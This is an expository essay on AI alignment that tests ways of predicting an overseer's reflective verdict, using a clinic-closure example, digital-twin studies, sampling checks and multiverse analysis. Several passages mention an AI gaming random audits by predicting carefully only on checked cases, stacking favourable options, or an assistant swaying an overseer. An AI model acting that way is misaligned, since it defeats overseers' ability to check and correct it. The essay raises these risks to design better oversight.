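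*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that the score is the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, so a score of 1.0 means that the simulation predicts someone's answers as well as they repeat them. It reports that simulations based on interviews alone scored 0.83 on the survey, and that adding survey data raised this to 0.86. Simulations given only demographic facts, such as age, scored 0.74. Scores were lower on personality questions (0.80) and economic games (0.66).

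A larger dataset, Twin-2K-500, contains more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that LLM twins built from it were 71.7% accurate, or 87.7% of the benchmark set by people's own consistency. This implies people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. The twins also reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested.

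These figures look less impressive beside a simple baseline. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins given a person's full record scored 0.748 for accuracy, and twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746. The difference could easily be due to chance. Random guessing scored 0.629, because the measure gives credit for near misses. The full record got the twins about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and demographics alone got them nearly as far.

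*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about predicting personality from people's writing. If most people score near the middle of a scale, a model that predicts a middle score for everyone has a low average error, but its predictions don't distinguish one person from another. Many of the models did roughly this, and GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one. An AI that predicted the clinic's overseer this way would predict a typical official's verdict, and would be least accurate for an unusual overseer.

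Better use of the survey data makes digital twins somewhat more accurate. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, reorganized each person's survey record into background, decision procedure and evaluation, which raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points on two small OpenAI models. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports a larger gain from learning which past answers matter for each new question. The share of exactly correct predictions rose from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. More capable models may do better than the small ones in these tests, but today's twins are too inaccurate to treat as copies of people.

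### What a good survey score leaves out

Even a perfect score on these tests would be weak evidence that a twin can predict reflection, because answering a survey question takes seconds. A twin that scores 1.0 has predicted Hugh's quick answers as accurately as he repeats them when asked again. Arthur needs to know what Hugh would say after hours of thought, when he may have changed his mind, and a twin built from past answers has mostly learned his earlier views.

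A designer can check an AI's prediction of a short reflection by having Hugh spend three hours on a question and comparing his verdict with the prediction. One researcher debating with Christiano similarly argued that designers can test short-term predictions about people against reality. Nobody can do this for a reflection of a thousand years, so the AI would have to assume that what it learned about short reflections still applies.

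The clinic example shows how a good model of someone's opinions can still get their verdict wrong. An AI could know the three arguments, the weight the overseer gives each, and the standard order, but not the overseer's habit of halving. It would then predict approval at +1, when the real overseer would reject the closure at −0.5. Testing the AI on easier questions might not reveal the mistake, because the habit makes no difference when all the arguments point the same way. Survey twins miss about half of the behavioural effects that researchers look for, and the overseer's habit is this kind of effect.

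If the habit is a bias, the designer should openly remove it from the reflection procedure. Here the AI has removed it by accident and presents the result as what the overseer would have said.

Christiano never expected exact predictions of a long reflection, and his rule of choosing the highest expected rating allows for uncertainty. This helps when the AI knows what it is uncertain about. Suppose it gives a probability *p* to the overseer having no such habit, and uses the final tally as the rating, with zero for keeping the clinic open. Closing the clinic then has an expected rating of

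*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−0.5) = 1.5*p* − 0.5

This is positive whenever *p* is above one third, so the AI could close the clinic while believing that the overseer would probably reject the closure. If it has never considered the habit, *p* is effectively 1, and it closes the clinic with full confidence.

### Ten good actions in a thousand

Prediction errors matter more when an AI uses predictions to choose among many actions. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 actions, of which the overseer would approve 10 on reflection. Its predictor recognizes all 10 and wrongly passes only 2% of the other 990, which is about 20:

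| | Overseer would approve | Overseer would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor passes | 10 | 20 |
| Predictor blocks | 0 | 970 |

The predictor judges 98% of the actions correctly, a far higher accuracy than any of the survey twins reached. Yet the overseer would reject 20 of the 30 actions the predictor passes, so an AI that picks one of the 30 at random will probably choose a bad one. For nine in ten of the passed actions to be good, the predictor could wrongly pass only about 0.11% of the bad ones, or roughly one action instead of 20.

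This gets worse as the AI searches through more actions. If it considers 100,000 and the overseer would still approve only 10, the same predictor passes about 2,000 bad ones, so only about one in 200 of the passed actions is good. If the overseer would instead approve 900 of the 1,000, the predictor wrongly passes only two. Prediction is therefore fairly safe for routine requests, most of which the overseer would be happy with, but much riskier when the AI looks for unusual plans, few of which the overseer would accept.

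A remedy that takes little of the overseer's time is to let the predictor shortlist actions and the overseer make the final choice. Reflecting on all 1,000 actions for three hours each would take 3,000 hours, while reflecting on the 30 shortlisted would take 90. If the AI needs only one approved action, the overseer can consider the 30 one at a time in random order. Finding a good one will take 31/11, or about 2.8, reflections on average, which is a little over eight hours. The overseer has to be careful, because the 20 bad actions on the shortlist already looked good to a model of the overseer, and some may look good to the real one too.

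### Checking a sample

When there are too many decisions for the overseer to make each one, they can still check some of the predictions by actually carrying out the reflection. If they check 50 of the 1,000 predictions at random, on average they will find one mistake, and the predictor will look excellent. If they instead check 10 of the 30 actions that the predictor passed, on average they will find six or seven mistakes. The designer should therefore sample mostly from the actions the AI is about to take, but include a few blocked actions, since a real predictor would wrongly block some good ones.

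A small sample cannot establish that mistakes are very rare. If the overseer checks *n* cases and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1%, the overseer needs about 300 checks without a mistake, or 900 hours at three hours each. To show that the predictor passes no more than 0.11% of bad actions, the overseer needs about 2,700 checks without a mistake on actions that the overseer would reject, or roughly four years of full-time work.

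The AI also must not know in advance which cases the overseer will check, or it could predict carefully only on those. The designer can prevent this by drawing the sample after the AI has committed to its predictions. For actions that are hard to undo, like closing the clinic, the overseer has to finish the check before the AI acts.

Even a perfect predictor will sometimes disagree with a check, because the overseer's verdict can vary from run to run. If the order of the arguments is random, the clinic's overseer rejects the closure in four runs out of six. The best single prediction is "reject", which matches a real run two thirds of the time. Two real runs agree with each other only 5/9 of the time, since both reject with probability 4/9 and both approve with probability 1/9. The prediction therefore scores 1.2 on the survey researchers' measure, so a prediction that scores 1.0 may not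 be the best possible.

The AI can also ask for a real reflection whenever it is unsure. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a test of this arrangement with paid survey respondents. A digital twin answered in the person's place when it was more than 75% confident, and otherwise passed the question to the person. It answered 51.1% of the questions. On a seven-point scale, its predictions were off by an average of 1.22 points across all the questions and 0.97 on those it answered, which implies an average error of about 1.5 on those it passed on. Its confidence was therefore a useful guide, though its confident answers were still off by about a point.

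An AI that doesn't know about the overseer's habit of halving would not pass the clinic question on, because it would be confident in its answer. A random check could catch that mistake if the sample included a question where the arguments conflict and the habit changes the verdict.

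## How one setting changes the effect of another

Whether an AI needs to know about the overseer's habit of halving depends on the other settings. In the order P, Q, R, the clinic closes with or without the habit, so an AI that has never noticed it still predicts the right verdict. In the standard order, the same AI gets the verdict wrong. A designer therefore can't settle the length of the reflection and the choice of advisers separately, because a change that matters a great deal under one set of choices may do nothing under another.

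### Twelve versions of the clinic question

Suppose the designer hasn't decided which of three orders to use, whether to stop after two arguments or hear all three, and whether unwelcome arguments should count half or in full. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of the procedure:

| Order | Half weight, two arguments | Half weight, all three | Full weight, two arguments | Full weight, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
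| R, P, Q | Approve (+1) | Reject (−0.5) | Approve (+4) | Approve (+1) |
| P, Q, R | Approve (+4.5) | Approve (+3.5) | Approve (+3) | Approve (+1) |
| Q, R, P | Reject (−5) | Reject (−2) | Reject (−5) | Approve (+1) |

The overseer rejects the closure in four versions and approves it in eight. As before, the order makes no difference to an overseer who hears every argument and counts each in full. But if time runs out after two arguments, the order matters even to an overseer without the habit. In the order Q, R, P, that overseer rejects at −5 without hearing that births are safer in the city.

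Extra time has no consistent effect either. If the overseer has the habit and the order is standard, hearing the third argument changes the verdict from approval to rejection. If the overseer lacks the habit and the order is Q, R, P, it changes the verdict from rejection to approval. In the other four combinations of order and weight, it doesn't change the verdict.

A designer who tests one change at a time can miss this interaction. For example, the overseer who has the habit stops at −5 after hearing Q and R. Letting them hear P as well raises the tally only to −2, and removing the habit alone leaves it at −5. Neither change alone produces approval, but making both raises the tally to +1, and the overseer approves.

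Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) recommends making the overseer more powerful gradually, because small changes are more predictable and each can draw on better assistants. This is sensible, but the overseer's verdict can change along the way. An overseer with the habit who hears only R and P approves at +1. If the designer adds the third argument, the overseer rejects at −0.5, and removing the habit then makes the overseer approve again. If the designer had removed the habit first, the overseer would have approved at every stage. The AI's behavior in the meantime therefore depends on which improvement comes first.

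### Combinations that cause trouble

**Long reflection with a persuasive assistant.** Suppose the overseer has rejected the closure with a tally of −0.5 after three hours, and an assistant that favours closure then finds one more minor point every hour, each worth +1. The first point counts half and brings the tally to zero. The second counts in full, and the overseer approves. ARC's paperclip advertisement works even more slowly. It would have no effect within Hugh's few hours, but a chain of delegates would run long enough for it to do damage. A short time limit therefore gives some protection against bad advice, and a designer who extends the limit needs stricter rules for advisers.

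The overseer may go astray even without an outside adviser. A commenter on Christiano's 2012 post *Formalizing value extrapolation* worried about giving the imagined person both complete control of their surroundings and unlimited computing power. The person might start innocently, by creating an attractive companion, and end up putting off the question indefinitely. The commenter also thought that early choices about the surroundings could shape all the later ones, so a longer reflection would make those early choices matter more.

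**Full information with an unchanged memory.** Suppose an overseer with no bias hears all three arguments but can recall only the last two when deciding. In the order P, Q, R, they recall Q and R, which add up to −5, and reject the closure. That order led to approval in every version in the table. In the other two orders they recall P and approve. A notepad would be enough for three arguments, but not for every fact relevant to a clinic. A designer who gives the overseer much more information must therefore also improve the overseer's memory, and eventually ends up with something like Carlsmith's galaxy Joe.

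The effect of using a panel depends on whether its members share an adviser. If eleven overseers each hear the arguments in their own random order, each independently approves the closure a third of the time, and a majority approves it only about 12% of the time. If one assistant briefs them all in the same random order, they all vote the same way, so the panel approves it a third of the time. If the assistant favours closure, it can present P first, and the panel then approves the closure 11 to 0.

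An AI's predictions of an overseer's reflection are harder to test when the hypothetical overseer differs greatly from the real one. Researchers can test digital twins against real people, but no real person has a perfect memory and no fear, so the AI has to rely on its own theory of what these changes do. A designer who insists on carrying out every reflection can't use such an overseer at all. A milder change can be tested on the real overseer, who could, for example, write down a weight for each argument before adding up the weights. This might remove the habit of halving without altering the overseer's mind, and the designer could compare the result with the AI's prediction.

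### Five proposals side by side

The main proposals differ on these settings, and each leaves some unspecified. In the table, H is the imagined person at the unlimited computer in Christiano's 2012 definition.

| Setting | A few hours (2014) | 2012 definition | Delegation chain (2021) | HCH | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A few hours | Up to H | A day at a time; the end is open | Open, both per copy and in number of levels | Open |
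| Information | The current situation; how much of it is open | Up to H | Answers to questions the delegate can understand | What Hugh knows, plus his copies' answers | More than people know now; how much is open |
| Arguments and their order | Open | Up to H | Open | Open | Open |
| Advisers | Open | Up to H | The AI, and any tools the delegates build | Copies of Hugh | Open |
| Psychology | Hugh as he is | H as recorded; later changes are up to H | Changes daily, with each self choosing the next | Hugh as he is | The people we wish we were |
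| Deciders | One | H, who may bring in others | One at a time, not always the same person | One | Humanity |
| Conflicting verdicts | Highest expected rating | One fixed number | Presume the majority is right; the exact rule is open | Open | Act only on strong agreement; how strong is open |
| Running or predicting | Predicting, with some questions to the real Hugh | Predicting | Predicting | Predicting | Predicting |

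No proposal fixes the order of the arguments, though the 2012 definition says who chooses it. How much the order matters depends on a proposal's other settings. Under the few-hours version, Hugh keeps any habit of halving he has, so he approves the closure in three of the six half-weight versions and rejects it in the other three. A single overseer improved along the lines of coherent extrapolated volition would presumably hear everything, and would lose the habit if they wished to. They would then approve at +1 in any order. This more ambitious proposal depends less on the order, but its predictions are much harder to check.

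The 2012 column looks complete because H makes most of the choices. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a 2012 reply to Christiano, objected that he had only formalized a way of handing the problem to simulated people. It favored working out the human decision procedure from neuroscience, improving that procedure by its own standards, and giving the result to an AI. But a person's standards can conflict, as they do for the overseer who wants to be both kinder and tougher, and the designer would still have to choose between them.

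In the HCH column, the choice of Hugh affects how much the tree can do. Christiano notes that the more guarded the person is, the less capable the system will be, and the more likely it is to reflect their interests. A cautious Hugh might refuse to read long or strange answers from his copies, which would protect him from some manipulation but also make him miss some good physics. Adding levels to the tree would therefore help him less than it would help a more trusting Hugh.

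An AI can't be certain what will happen tomorrow, so each delegate in the chain really chooses a range of possible successors with different probabilities. This leaves open how to combine the successors' preferences. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged the question and expected to find an answer, but did not give one.

### A test from statistics

Researchers preparing data for statistical analysis also make choices that nobody can fully justify, such as which participants to exclude and how to transform or code the answers. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, pointed out that the same raw data can therefore produce many data sets, each with its own result. They suggested analysing all the reasonable data sets instead of picking one.

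Steegen and colleagues took their example from research on how women's fertility relates to their religiosity and political attitudes. Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing transparency through a multiverse analysis (and a few other things)*, report that in one of the original results, the relation between fertility and religiosity differed between single women and women in committed relationships, with a p-value of 0.012. If there were no real difference, a difference at least that large would appear only about 1.2% of the time. The finding is publishable by the usual standard, but Steegen and colleagues used it to show that a single data set can mislead. Analysing alternative data sets shows how far the conclusion depends on arbitrary choices, and which choices matter most.

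Short and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, observe that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. The same is true of a reflection procedure. Three hours is a defensible length for the clinic question, and so is a week. A designer could test any definition of "on reflection" as follows:

1. List the options for each setting that a reasonable person could defend, without looking at the verdicts they lead to.
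2. Combine the options in every possible way, leaving out combinations that make no sense.
3. Find the verdict under each combination.
4. Report how many verdicts agree, and which settings change them.

This test shows how much the designer's choices affect the verdict, whereas repeating one procedure shows the effect of chance. For the clinic, the report would show that 8 of 12 versions approve the closure and that the order matters most. Changing the order can reverse the verdict under three of the four combinations of length and weight. Changing the length reverses it in two of six cases, as does changing the weight.

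The count of 8 out of 12 depends on which versions are on the list, so it is not a probability. If the list includes all six possible orders, 15 of 24 versions approve. If the designer regards the habit as a bias and drops the versions that include it, five of the remaining six approve. If the designer keeps the habit as part of who the overseer is and drops the versions that stop early, only one of three approves. People who disagree about the verdict can then see that they are arguing about which versions are defensible.

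An AI that wants the clinic closed could also add favorable options to the list. Adding the order P, R, Q would produce four more approvals, for a total of 12 out of 16, so the AI should not write the list. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016), a commentary on multiverse analysis, warns that even stating a hypothesis in advance can drive researchers to construct data that support it. Ideally, the people who choose the options would not know which verdict the AI wants.

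The test also grows quickly as settings are added. Three options for each of the eight settings make 3⁸ = 6,561 procedures, and at three hours each, running them all would take almost ten years of full-time work. A random sample of 100 would take 300 hours and estimate the share of approvals to within about ten percentage points. If the procedures aren't run, the AI has to predict the verdicts, and it may make the same mistake throughout. For example, an AI that didn't know about the habit of halving would fill in the left half of the clinic table as if it were the right half, and report 10 approvals out of 12.

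### When the settings disagree

If every version leads to the same verdict, nobody needs to choose between them. If they disagree, the AI could ask its overseer, wait, take a step that people can undo, or decline to act.

The AI could ask the clinic's overseer whether they want the decision to depend on which argument they hear first. This is better than asking again whether to close the clinic, which would only add another verdict reached in some particular order. Christiano wanted Hugh to make Arthur consult the real Hugh in some high-stakes cases even when Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur will also ask when he wrongly thinks he knows it. The AI should probably ask before showing the overseer the table, because someone who already knows which settings lead to closing the clinic can choose them for that reason. The overseer may give different answers on different days, and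 may resent being asked about procedures several times a day.

The overseer can wait. In the online discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, someone working on ARC's agenda hopes that AI will give people time and safety to figure out what they want while keeping their options open. People should decide when and how AI takes part in this, instead of accepting its influence to stay competitive. Waiting works best when the overseer will learn something in the meantime, such as whether the ambulance base will open. But with fifty births a year, each month of waiting affects about four families.

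The AI could propose a more reversible step, moving births to the city for three months while the midwives stay on the payroll and the building stays equipped. The trial would show how many women arrive in time, which reflection on the three arguments can't reveal. But it would not be fully reversible, because a baby could die on the road and the midwives may start looking for other jobs. The AI would have to put the trial through the same versions of the procedure as the closure, and the trial may fail some of them.

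A strict rule would have the AI **decline** whenever any version rejects the action. Christiano and colleagues suggested a similar rule for detecting whether anyone has tampered with a camera. They would train several AI "reporters" and distrust an action if even one reported tampering. A minority's rejection deserves weight because the minority may have noticed something the others missed. That reason is weak in the clinic case, where two of the four rejections come from overseers who never heard about the safer births. Christiano and colleagues also warned that their rule would fail if the reporters were chosen for their diversity, and a list of settings is meant to be diverse.

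If the health authority had already scheduled the closure and the villagers had asked the AI to stop it, an AI that declined would let the clinic close.
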